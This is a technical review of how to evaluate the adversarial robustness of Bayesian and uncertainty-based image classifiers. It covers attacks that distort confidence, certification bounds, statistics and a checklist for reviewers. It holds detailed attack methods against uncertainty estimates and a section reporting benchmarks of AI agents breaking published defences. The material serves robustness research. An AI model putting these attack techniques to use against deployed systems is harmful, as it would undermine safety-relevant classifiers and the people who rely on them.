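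An attacker can also make familiar inputs look unfamiliar. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) tested this attack and its reverse on Dirichlet-based models. These models predict a distribution over class probabilities in a single pass, so they can estimate epistemic uncertainty without sampling weights. The researchers used the area under the precision–recall curve to measure how well uncertainty separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN. PostNet, one of these models, scored 81.8% without an attack. A perturbation of Euclidean length 0.5 reduced the score to 22.4% when applied to the familiar images and to 23.3% when applied to the unfamiliar ones.

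Kopetzki and colleagues found that under PGD attacks on the label, larger perturbations were harder to detect from the model's uncertainty. PostNet's score for detecting attacked CIFAR-10 images fell from 66.9% at a perturbation length of 0.2 to 31.2% at 4.0. The researchers had expected larger perturbations to be easier to detect, since these move an image further from the training data. But a larger perturbation also gives the attacker more room to find a point where the model is confident.

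They then tried adversarial training against both kinds of attack, and training with random noise. The models became robust at recognising either familiar or unfamiliar images, but not both. To measure this without relying on an attack, they used randomised smoothing to certify decisions about familiarity. With ordinary training and the smallest noise level, PostNet correctly identified 99.3% of SVHN images as unfamiliar, with a certificate for each. But it also wrongly called 74.9% of CIFAR-10 images unfamiliar, again with certificates, because a certificate guarantees only that a decision is stable.

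### Reversing confidence without changing labels

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that leaves every predicted label unchanged, so a company that monitors only its model's accuracy would not detect it. The attack takes one signed step that lowers the model's confidence if the prediction is correct and raises it if the prediction is wrong. If the step would change the label, the attack halves it and tries again, up to 15 times.

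They measured the damage by the mean error rate over all rejection rates, which is essentially one minus ASA. In one white-box test, they attacked EfficientNetB0, an ordinary ImageNet classifier, and used its highest softmax probability as its confidence. Changes of at most 0.005 per pixel raised the mean error rate from 6.9% to 55.3% and left accuracy at 77.67%. The formula above gives a maximum of 55.8% for a model with that accuracy, so the attack had made nearly every wrong answer more confident than nearly every right one. If a user had accepted only the most confident fifth of the answers, almost all of them would have been wrong.

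BNN-like models were also vulnerable. An attacker who could see only the model's labels raised the mean error rate of Monte Carlo dropout with 30 passes from 9.5% to 27.5% by changing each pixel by up to 0.05. The results were almost the same with 10 passes. Deep ensembles were more robust than single networks, and robustness increased with ensemble size.

The white-box tests on dropout compared attacking the entropy directly with switching dropout off and attacking the resulting network's softmax probability. The entropy attack was slightly more effective for very small perturbations, but the softmax attack was much more effective for larger ones. An evaluator should therefore try attacks on simpler measures of confidence, even if the system's rejection rule uses entropy.

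The attack needs the true label of every image, or a good guess from another model, to determine which answers to make less confident. PGD+ does not need these labels because it causes the errors itself.

### Steering the whole prediction

An attacker might want to change properties of a BNN's prediction other than its entropy. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) gives a general method for doing this, including for regression, where the model predicts a number. It divides attacks into those on a single summary of the prediction and those on the entire predictive distribution.

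#### Attacks on an expectation

Let $g(x',y)$ be any quantity that depends on the altered input $x'$ and the outcome $y$, such as the cost of a decision. The attacker wants its expected value under the posterior, $\mu(x')$, to approach a target $G^*$:

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\ \big\|\mu(x')-G^*\big\|^2\qquad\qquad\mu(x')=\mathbb E_{y\mid x',D}\big[g(x',y)\big]$$

If $g$ is a vector with a 1 for class $y$ and zeros elsewhere, then $\mu(x')$ is the posterior predictive mean. To make the classifier uncertain, the attacker chooses a target that gives every class the same probability.

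The gradient is $2(\mu-G^*)^\top\nabla\mu$, a product of two expectations. If the attacker estimates both from the same posterior samples, their errors tend to be correlated and bias the product. Arce and colleagues therefore draw separate samples for each factor, so that the errors are independent and cancel on average.

#### Attacks on the predictive distribution

In the second kind of attack, the attacker chooses a complete target distribution $\pi_A(y)$ and minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from it to the model's prediction. In terms of the posterior samples $w$, the gradient is

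$$-\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_A}\left[\frac{\mathbb E_{w}\big[\nabla_{x'}\,p(y\mid x',w)\big]}{\mathbb E_{w}\big[p(y\mid x',w)\big]}\right]$$

If $\pi_A$ puts all its probability on one class, this is an ordinary targeted attack on the loss of the average. It has the same difficulty, because a ratio of sample averages is biased, and the bias can reverse the gradient's sign. Suppose half of the sampled networks give the target class a probability of 0.8, which falls at a rate of 0.12 as a pixel brightens. The other half give it 0.2, which rises at a rate of 0.10. The mean probability is 0.5 and changes at a rate of −0.01, so the true slope of its logarithm is −0.02, and the attacker should darken the pixel.

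| Posterior samples in the estimate | Expected slope |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.175 |
| 2 | +0.078 |
| 4 | +0.022 |
| 8 | −0.002 |
| Unlimited | −0.020 |

With four samples or fewer, the expected slope has the wrong sign, and repeating the estimate many times does not correct it.

Arce and colleagues remove the bias with a method called multi-level Monte Carlo. Let $h_M$ be the estimate from $M$ samples. The exact value equals a cheap estimate plus an endless series of corrections, one each time the number of samples doubles:

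$$\mathbb E[h_{M_0}]+\sum_{\ell=1}^{\infty}\mathbb E\big[h_{M_0 2^{\ell}}-h_{M_0 2^{\ell-1}}\big]$$

In the example, with $M_0=1$, this series begins $0.175-0.097-0.056-0.024$ and converges to −0.020. The attacker cannot compute every term, but can pick one at random, compute it and divide it by the probability of picking it, which gives the correct sum on average. To reduce noise, the attacker computes each correction from a single set of samples, taking the estimate from the whole set and subtracting the mean of the estimates from its two halves.

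High levels need many samples, so the attacker rarely picks them, drawing level $\ell$ with probability proportional to $2^{-\tau\ell}$. The expected number of samples per level drawn is finite if $\tau > 1$ and is about $2.2M_0$ at $\tau=1.5$.

The experiments do not show how much this correction improves an attack. Arce and colleagues confirmed on a simple problem that their gradients are unbiased, but they compared the attacks only with one-step versions, not with attacks that take many steps using the ordinary biased estimate. For a classifier, 10 to 100 samples per step may make the bias negligible.

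#### Digits and letters

Their classification experiment used a small variational BNN with two hidden layers of ten units, trained on MNIST digits. The unfamiliar images came from notMNIST, which contains the letters A to J in the same format. With perturbations of Euclidean length 0.5, both kinds of attack raised the entropy of digits so much that it no longer distinguished them from letters. If pixels run from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by only 0.018 gives a perturbation of this length.

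Lowering the entropy of letters was harder, though a length of 0.5 still removed most of the difference between the two groups. One likely reason is that the classifier becomes uncertain about an image as soon as it reaches a border between classes, but becomes confident only when the image is well inside a class. The two kinds of attack worked about equally well on letters, but attacking the whole distribution worked better on digits. On an equal mixture of attacked digits and letters, selective accuracy fell sharply at every rejection rate. The network is tiny by current standards, so this experiment mainly shows that the method works.

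An attacker cannot always change a model's uncertainty. In Bayesian linear regression, the variance of a prediction is a noise term that does not depend on the input, plus a term for uncertainty about the weights. With 1,000 training points, nearly all of the variance was noise, so attacks on uncertainty were ineffective. With only 10 points, attacks could increase the variance by moving inputs away from the training data. Classifiers have no comparable protection, because the uncertainty in each network's class probabilities changes with the input.

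### Attackers who don't know the model

Arce and colleagues also tested gray-box attackers, who know only part of the system. If the attacker is considering several candidate models, the Bayesian approach is to give each one a prior probability and attack their weighted average. The experiments used a simpler attack, computed on a substitute model and then applied to the real one, a BNN that predicts wine quality from 11 chemical measurements. The attacker aimed to raise a wine's expected quality to 3 with perturbations of length 0.5.

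| What the attacker knows | Typical distance from the target |
|---|---|
| Everything | about 0 |
| Everything except the architecture | about 0 |
| Only the 7 most informative measurements | 0.43 |
| Only a third of the training data | 0.73 |
| Only the 7 least informative measurements | 1.36 |

The attackers' success depended more on having good data than on knowing the architecture. When they tried to change the whole predictive distribution, only those with the seven least informative measurements did much worse than the white-box attack.

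A second experiment, on a linear regression model, had a different outcome. The attacker used a different prior and a different dataset from the same source. Attacks on the mean still worked for small perturbations, but attacks that aimed to raise the variance while keeping the mean never succeeded, whatever their size. Both experiments concern regression, so it is uncertain how well gray-box attacks on entropy work against Bayesian image classifiers.

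*The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (Grosse, Smith and colleagues, 2018) used a Gaussian process classifier as the substitute because its uncertainty varies more smoothly than a BNN's. The attack searched for the smallest perturbation that made the classifier wrong with more than 95% confidence and no more uncertain than it had been about the original input. On five two-class problems, including pairs of digits and spam detection, the attack always changed the substitute's label, although confidence often stopped just short of the target. In most of the problems, the perturbations were hardly larger than those from an attack that sought high confidence alone.

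They then applied the same inputs to a BNN, which misclassified many of them with high confidence and low uncertainty. The BNN also misclassified some adversarial inputs built on an ordinary neural network, but was generally uncertain when it did. An evaluator who tests a detector only with attacks transferred from an ordinary network may therefore overestimate how well it works. The evidence comes from small problems, and some of the perturbations to clothing images were large.

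Galil and El-Yaniv also found that the choice of substitute mattered. They used substitute models to attack an ensemble of five ResNet-50 networks, changing each pixel by up to 0.05. The mean error rate rose from 6.4% to 29.1% with substitutes of different architectures, and to 38.1% with substitutes of the same architecture.

### What a claim of robust detection implies

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that any detector robust at radius $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier that never refuses to answer and is at least as robust at radius $\epsilon/2$. Here a detector is robust on an image if it classifies the original correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within the radius. The result closely links detecting adversarial inputs to classifying them correctly, although many researchers have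 treated detection as easier.

If the detector accepts an input, the classifier returns the detector's label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches within $\epsilon/2$ of the original for any input that the detector accepts, and returns that input's label.

Suppose $\epsilon=8/255$ and an attacker has changed a photograph by at most $4/255$. The search must find an accepted input, because the original photograph is within $4/255$ of the changed one and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is at most $4/255+4/255=8/255$ from the original. Since the detector is robust at that distance and accepted this input, its label is correct.

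Conversely, a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ can serve as a detector at $\epsilon$ if it rejects every input that has a differently classified point within $\epsilon/2$. Allowing a classifier to reject inputs therefore increases the radius at which it is robust by at most about a factor of two. The same factor appears in the opening example, where the attacker had to move the margin twice as far.

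Tramèr uses the theorem to check published claims. Subtracting the detector's false alarm rate, the share of attacks it misses and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100% gives the minimum robust accuracy a claim implies. For one CIFAR-10 detector, the reported rates were at most 20%, 19% and 5%, respectively, for perturbations of Euclidean length 4, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56%. By the theorem, one could use this detector to build a classifier with that robust accuracy at length 2, but the best such classifier Tramèr knew of had 10%. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far better than the state of the art at the time. Most of their evaluations had used only fixed attacks that ignored the detector.

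This is a reason to doubt the claims, but it doesn't refute them. The search in the construction is far too slow for a neural network, so a detector could be as good as claimed without yielding a usable classifier. Tramèr argues that even a classifier this slow would be surprising, because existing evidence suggests that robustness is limited more by training data than by computation. Certified results fit the theorem closely. The best certified classifier in the comparison had 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $4/255$, and a certified detector had 37% at $8/255$.

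The check does not work for an ASA such as HMC's 60.16%, because an average over rejection rates does not give the error rates at any one threshold. The proof also requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, which excludes limits on an attack such as the size of a sticker on a road sign. The theorem does not cover attackers who want the system to reject valid inputs, because the definition of robustness counts every rejected perturbation as a success for the defence.

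## Measuring, reporting and judging the result

An evaluation records, for each test image, whether any attack made the model fail. Four sources of randomness affect the resulting robust accuracy: the choice of test images, the posterior draws behind each prediction, the attack's starting points and the training seed.

### Four sources of variation

The test images are a sample of all the images the model might meet. If a share $\hat a$ of $n$ images survives, an approximate 95% interval for the whole population is

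$$\hat a\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat a(1-\hat a)}{n}}$$

With 1,000 images, the uncertainty is therefore about 1.4 percentage points either way for a robust accuracy of 5%, and 3.1 points for 50%. With only 100 images, the uncertainty at 5% is 4.3 points. The formula fails when the measured robust accuracy is 0%, because it gives an interval of zero width. The upper limit is then about $3/n$, or 0.3% for 1,000 images.

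Two models tested on the same images need a paired comparison. Suppose both models classify 240 of 1,000 attacked images correctly, only the first is correct on another 60, and only the second on another 40. Their accuracies are 30% and 28%. Treating the results as independent gives an uncertainty of 4.0 points on the difference. But the difference depends only on the 100 images where just one model is correct, which gives an uncertainty of $1.96\sqrt{100}/1000$, or 2.0 points.

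The interval above includes the variation from posterior draws if every image gets its own fresh draws, because each image then contributes one random outcome. If all images share a stored set of samples, an unusually good set raises every result together, and the interval does not include this variation. That does not matter for a system that will always use that set, but a claim about HMC as a method needs a second chain.

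The evaluator should never average results over attack restarts. Suppose each of five restarts makes the model misclassify 80% of the images, but not the same 80%, and the model classifies only 5% of the images correctly under all five. Its robust accuracy is then 5%, because an attacker needs only one perturbation that works on each image. Averaging the restarts would overstate it as 20%.

Training seeds matter when a claim is about a kind of network rather than one trained copy. If five copies have robust accuracies of 4.1%, 4.6%, 5.0%, 5.3% and 6.0%, the mean is 5.0% and the standard deviation is 0.7 points. The 95% interval for the mean is ±0.9 points, using the t-distribution because the sample is small. Zimmermann's comment on *Adv-BNN*, for example, gives no spread between training runs, so the retrained BNN's lead of 0.6 points over an ordinary network could easily disappear with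 another seed.

None of these intervals accounts for the error from a weak attack. The 97.0% that Carbone and colleagues measured for an HMC network has a sampling uncertainty of only 1.5 points, yet their own random-noise test showed that it was at least 12 points too high. Testing more images would have reduced the sampling uncertainty but not this error.

### Repeated tries can make a model look too weak

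Most faults in an evaluation make the model look too strong. A classifier with fresh random draws is also open to the opposite error. If fresh draws misclassify an altered image 1% of the time, the chance of at least one error in 100 tries is

$$1-0.99^{100}=63\%$$

An attack that stops at the first wrong label would then usually count this image as a success, although the system classifies it correctly 99 times out of 100. Many attacks query the model far more often. An attack that checks the label after each of 40 steps from 10 starting points makes 400 queries, and it would have a 98% chance of finding an error even if its steps had no effect.

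| Chance of a correct answer to one query | All correct in 20 queries | All correct in 100 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 90% | 12% | below 0.01% |

An evaluation should score the final image with draws that the attack did not use, and state how many queries the threat model allows. If it allows one submission, the score is the average chance of a correct answer. If the attacker may resubmit the same image $N$ times, the score is the average of $p^N$ over the images, where $p$ is the chance of a correct answer for each image. This second score is legitimate, but it needs the same calculation on unaltered images so that readers can tell how much of the damage comes from the attack and how much from the repetition.

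Lucas and colleagues estimated $p$ efficiently by computing the base classifier's answer on 100,000 noisy copies of each test image, shuffling the answers and grouping them into predictions of whatever size they wanted to study. An evaluator can do the same with a BNN by running 10,000 posterior samples on an attacked image and grouping the outputs into 100 predictions of 100 samples each. Regrouping the same outputs shows how the result would change with 10 or 50 samples per prediction. The number of predictions limits the precision of the estimate. If all 100 are correct, the chance of an error could still be as high as 3%.

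### Certificates as lower bounds

Attacks can only lower the estimate of robust accuracy, so a certificate has to supply the lower bound. For a BNN, it can cover two different properties. In *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023) call them probabilistic robustness and decision robustness. Let $T$ be the set of permitted versions of an image and $y$ its true label:

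$$\begin{aligned}
\text{probabilistic:}\quad & \Pr_{w\sim p(w\mid D)}\big(\text{network } w \text{ predicts } y \text{ for every } x'\in T\big)\\
\text{decision:}\quad & \arg\max_k\ \bar p(k\mid x')=y\ \text{ for every } x'\in T
\end{aligned}$$

An evaluation can measure either the share of sampled networks that are robust on their own or the robustness of their averaged prediction. Only the second gives a lower bound on the robust accuracy of a system that uses the posterior predictive mean.

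High probabilistic robustness does not guarantee that the averaged prediction is robust. Suppose there are two classes, and 90% of the networks are robust but give the true class a probability of only 0.51. If an attack reduces the probability from the other 10% to zero, the mean is about 0.46 and the predicted label is wrong. But if a system answers with one randomly drawn network, and 90% of the networks are robust, it is guaranteed to be right at least 90% of the time, even if the attacker sees which network was drawn.

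#### How the proof works

A verifier for an ordinary network starts with a range of values for each pixel and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain each unit's output. A verifier for a BNN also uses a range for each weight. If an input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and its weight between 0.8 and 1.2, their product lies between 0.32 and 0.72. A box of weights consists of one range for every weight, and a single calculation covers all the networks whose weights lie inside it.

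To certify the averaged prediction, Wicker and colleagues divide the weight space into boxes and find the lowest probability that any network in each box can give the true class. They then average these minimums, weighting each by the posterior probability of its box. In a two-class problem, the calculation might look like this.

| Part of the posterior | Share | Lowest true-class probability | Contribution |
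|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 60% | 0.90 | 0.540 |
| Box 2 | 30% | 0.45 | 0.135 |
| Everything else | 10% | 0 (assumed) | 0 |
| Averaged prediction | 100% | | at least 0.675 |

The mean stays above one half, so no permitted perturbation changes the label. But the verifier can prove individual robustness only for the networks in box 1, which gives a probabilistic robustness of at least 60%.

Boxes work poorly as the number of weights grows. With 1,000 independent Gaussian weights, a box that contains 99% of each weight's distribution contains only 0.004% of the whole posterior. To contain 90% of the posterior, every range has to extend almost four standard deviations either side of its mean, and ranges that wide produce loose bounds on the output. A stored set of samples avoids this problem because each sample is an ordinary network, so the evaluator can bound each one with existing tools and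 average the bounds. The averaged bound may still be loose, because each network's minimum can occur at a different perturbation.

#### What researchers have certified

Cardelli and colleagues gave the first guarantees of this kind in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019). As Wicker and colleagues note, the earlier statistical methods covered only probabilistic robustness, and their bounds hold only with a chosen level of confidence. In a simple version that uses Hoeffding's inequality, an evaluator must sample 738 networks and decide whether each one is robust in order to estimate the share of robust networks to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. The later method has no such chance of error, and it gives upper bounds as well as lower ones.

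The demonstrated radii are small. One of the 2023 examples, on road signs with two classes, covers changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, a quarter of the usual limit for CIFAR-10. For a photograph of a speed limit sign, the lower bound on the probability of the correct class was 0.81. For a nonsense sign, the same method proved that no permitted change could raise the probability of either class above 0.75, so the network stays uncertain. Such a certificate could support a rejection rule. The road-sign networks had 471,000 weights, and Wicker and colleagues obtained useful bounds on them by combining the method with adversarial training. Their certified training, proposed in 2021, extends to MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10.

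Newer work makes the bounds tighter. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) expands the boxes step by step and uses the network's gradient to search for safe weights. Its bounds on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were up to 40% tighter than those of the best earlier method. They apply to individual sampled networks, so they cannot serve as a lower bound for the averaged prediction. *BNN-DP* (2023) instead certifies BNNs by dynamic programming.

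#### Combining a certificate with an attack

Suppose a verifier proves the averaged prediction correct on 620 of 1,000 images, and the model misclassifies 240 others, either from the start or under attack. The robust accuracy on these 1,000 images is then between 62% and 76%. A longer attack or a tighter proof is worth the computation on the remaining 140 images, which are undecided. Sampling error widens the range to roughly 59–79% for the whole population.

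The certification and attack results have to use the same images, radius, norm, preprocessing and prediction rule. If they do, comparing them also tests the code, because an image with both a certificate and a successful attack means there is a mistake in one of them.

### Models trained against attacks

A model trained on attacked images may learn to withstand one attack and remain vulnerable to others within the same radius, so the final test needs attacks not used in training. For example, *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) hardens its models by training them on FGSM perturbations and also uses FGSM as the main gradient-based test. The auditing task has other components, but the FGSM result alone cannot show that the hardened models resist PGD.

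*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, October 2025) is a more careful example. The researchers treat the attack as uncertain and train a BNN on a distribution of altered images instead of one worst case. Their classifier is a small convolutional network trained on MNIST with variational inference. The table gives its accuracy under perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 2, which is the length of a change of 0.07 in every pixel.

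| Defence | Clean | One-step PGD | 50-step PGD | PGD+ | Entropy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 32% | 6% | 53% | 89% |
| Conventional adversarial training | 87% | 44% | 14% | 60% | 79% |
| One-step attacks with noise, half the data clean | 96% | 81% | 67% | 84% | 93% |
| Mixture of attacks | 97% | 86% | 70% | 87% | 94% |
| Learned attacker, half the data clean | 96% | 81% | 60% | 83% | 93% |
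| Purification of the input at test time | 89% | 83% | 81% | 84% | 88% |

The 50-step PGD attack is the relevant test of accuracy. PGD+ lowers accuracy much less because half of its 50 steps target uncertainty. In this paper those steps raise entropy, whereas in the original PGD+ they lowered it. Raising the entropy of a confident wrong answer moves the image back towards a border between classes, where the predicted label may become correct again. This probably explains why the undefended network scores 53% under PGD+ but 6% under PGD.

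The attacks in training and testing overlap. The training mixture consists of random noise and one-step attacks on three losses: cross-entropy, a margin loss and entropy. All four test attacks follow the gradient of cross-entropy, of entropy or of both. Arce and colleagues still made the test harder than the training by using up to 50 steps and twice the mixture's radius. The learned attacker is a separate network that generates perturbations, so training against it did not expose the model to the test attacks. That model's 60% is therefore better evidence that the benefit carries over to attacks not used in training.

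However, they report no gradient-free or transfer attack. The purification defence needs one most. It compares the incoming image with a sample of training images and averages the BNN's predictions for those training images, weighting each by how likely that image is to be the original. These weights can saturate, as logits do. The defence's accuracy falls by only 2 points when the attack goes from 1 to 50 steps, while the other trained defences lose 14 to 30. This could mean either that the defence is robust or that the later steps have no useful gradient.

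The conventional adversarial training baseline is also weak. It uses one-step attacks, and its clean accuracy is 9 points below the undefended network's. The results show that the new training methods greatly improve on an undefended BNN under PGD. To show an advantage over adversarial training, they would have to be compared with a network trained on multi-step PGD and tuned with the same care.

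### Two recent papers under the same checks

#### Noise inside the network

Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, add random noise to one layer of a small convolutional network. An evaluator faces the same problem of random predictions as with a Bayesian classifier, although the method is not Bayesian inference. They measure how attacks change the layer's activations, give the noise the same pattern of correlations as those changes, and retrain the later layers on clean images. They test the network on FashionMNIST with four attacks: PGD, AutoPGD (a self-tuning version of PGD), a one-step attack and the gradient-free Square Attack. These are the accuracies at a radius of 0.16.

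| Attack | Structured noise | Unstructured noise | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 50% | 35% | 16% |
| PGD | 35% | 9% | 0% |
| AutoPGD | 33% | 4% | 0% |
| Square Attack | 75% | 59% | 6% |

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Classifiers* has good statistics. It reports 95% intervals from ten networks trained from independent starting weights, with new attacks generated for each. For structured noise, the intervals are only one or two points either way. The iterative attacks also do more damage than the single-step attack, as they should.

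The paper's main weakness is that it does not describe averaging gradients over noise draws. If each gradient came from a single draw, the attack followed a noisy direction, and more noise would make it fail more often whether or not the model was more robust. Consistent with this, stronger noise improved accuracy under the gradient attacks at medium and large radii but not under Square Attack, and it lowered clean accuracy. The Square Attack result is not conclusive, because that attack compares model outputs and random noise disturbs those comparisons too.

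The text also doesn't match the table. The text reports 55% accuracy for structured noise under AutoPGD at a radius of 0.166, but the table lists 33% at 0.16. Elsewhere, the paper reports 54–55% at 0.10, so the 0.166 is probably a mistake.

The results are reasonable evidence that correlated noise hinders these attacks more than uncorrelated noise of the same strength, but weak evidence for the absolute level of robustness. The network is small, so averaging a few hundred draws at each step would take little compute, and attacking the network with its noise switched off would provide a transfer test. Preble and colleagues present the method modestly, calling it a proof of concept and reporting that ordinary adversarial training did better, with 74% against 57% under PGD at 0.1.

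#### Random-set networks compared with BNNs

The doctoral thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) proposes a network that assigns belief to sets of classes, such as "cat or dog", and then converts these beliefs into one probability per class. The thesis reports that this network is more robust than existing approaches, including BNNs and deep ensembles. It tests robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with FGSM and PGD (10 steps of 1/255).

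Results from these settings can't justify a ranking on MNIST, because tuning and random seeds alone can change the order at small radii. Starting from the original image, ten steps of 1/255 change a pixel by at most 0.04, compared with the usual limit of 0.3. The FGSM examples go only up to 0.05. On CIFAR-10, the attack can reach the standard limit of 8/255 in eight steps, which leaves only two for changing direction.

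The two models also use different prediction rules, so the attack on the BNN has to follow the averaged probabilities, while the attack on the new network has to follow the conversion from sets to classes. If the attack suits one rule better, the model with the other rule will look more robust than it is by comparison. Repeating the test with hundreds of steps, several starting points and the full range of radii would show whether the ranking holds.

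### Attacks written by AI agents

Software for Bayesian models offers little help with any of this. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) describes a library with 26 measures of model quality in seven categories, including calibration, selective classification and the detection of unfamiliar inputs, but no category for robustness to attack. Researchers therefore usually write or adapt their own attacks, and AI agents may be able to do part of that work.

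*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can break published defences for image classifiers without human help. It has 51 implementations from research code and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The language model receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to return versions of the images altered within the standard radius. An attack succeeds if the classifier's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

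| Agent | Simplified defences broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

These models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and AI agents have become far more capable since, so 37% is a lower bound on what current agents can do.

The agents' failures are more useful to an evaluator. In the preprint, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) divided the task into four steps and counted how many of the 51 research defences Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed each step for. It made 31 run correctly and 22 differentiable, and found a working FGSM attack on 13 and a working PGD attack on 11. When a defence had misleading gradients, the agent never found the remedy. It also abandoned some correct versions of randomised defences because their outputs did not exactly match the original's, even though random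 outputs cannot be expected to match. An agent working on a BNN would need a better test, such as fixing the random seed or comparing averages over many draws.

The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so authors can afford to run an agent against their own model before publishing. As with any attack, only a success is conclusive, since a failure does not prove that the model is robust. Authors also need to compute the final score with posterior draws that the agent could not query.

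### Checklist for authors and reviewers

| Item | What authors should report | What should worry a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction rule | Formula, number of posterior samples, preprocessing, rejection threshold | A verbal description that fits more than one formula |
| Threat model | Goal, access, norm, pixel scale, radii, number of submissions | One small radius, or a radius without its norm |
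| Attack objective | The loss, and the number of samples per gradient step | One sample per step, or the average loss, against an averaged prediction |
| Code | Clean loss, share of zero gradients, mode of each layer | A loss near 1.46 on confident, correct ten-class predictions; many zero gradients |
| Attack strength | Step size, steps, restarts, and evidence that more of each changes nothing | Too few steps to cross the permitted region |
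| Independent attacks | Results of transfer and gradient-free attacks | A weaker attacker beats the white-box attack |
| Known answers | Accuracy when the radius covers the whole pixel range | Anything above zero |
| Rejection | An attack on the measure of uncertainty that the system uses | Attacks on the label only |
| Adversarial training | Separate lists of training and test attacks | The same attack in both lists |
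| Scoring | Saved images, a separate script, new posterior draws, a rule for repeated queries | A search that stops at the first lucky error |
| Statistics | Number of images, worst result per image, interval, spread over training seeds | An average over restarts, or one trained copy |
| Baseline | Same architecture, similar clean accuracy, equal tuning | A baseline with much lower clean accuracy |
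| Lower bound | A certificate for the same rule and radius, or a statement that there is none | A certificate for single samples in support of the averaged prediction |
| Materials | Code, weights or posterior samples, and attacked images | No code |
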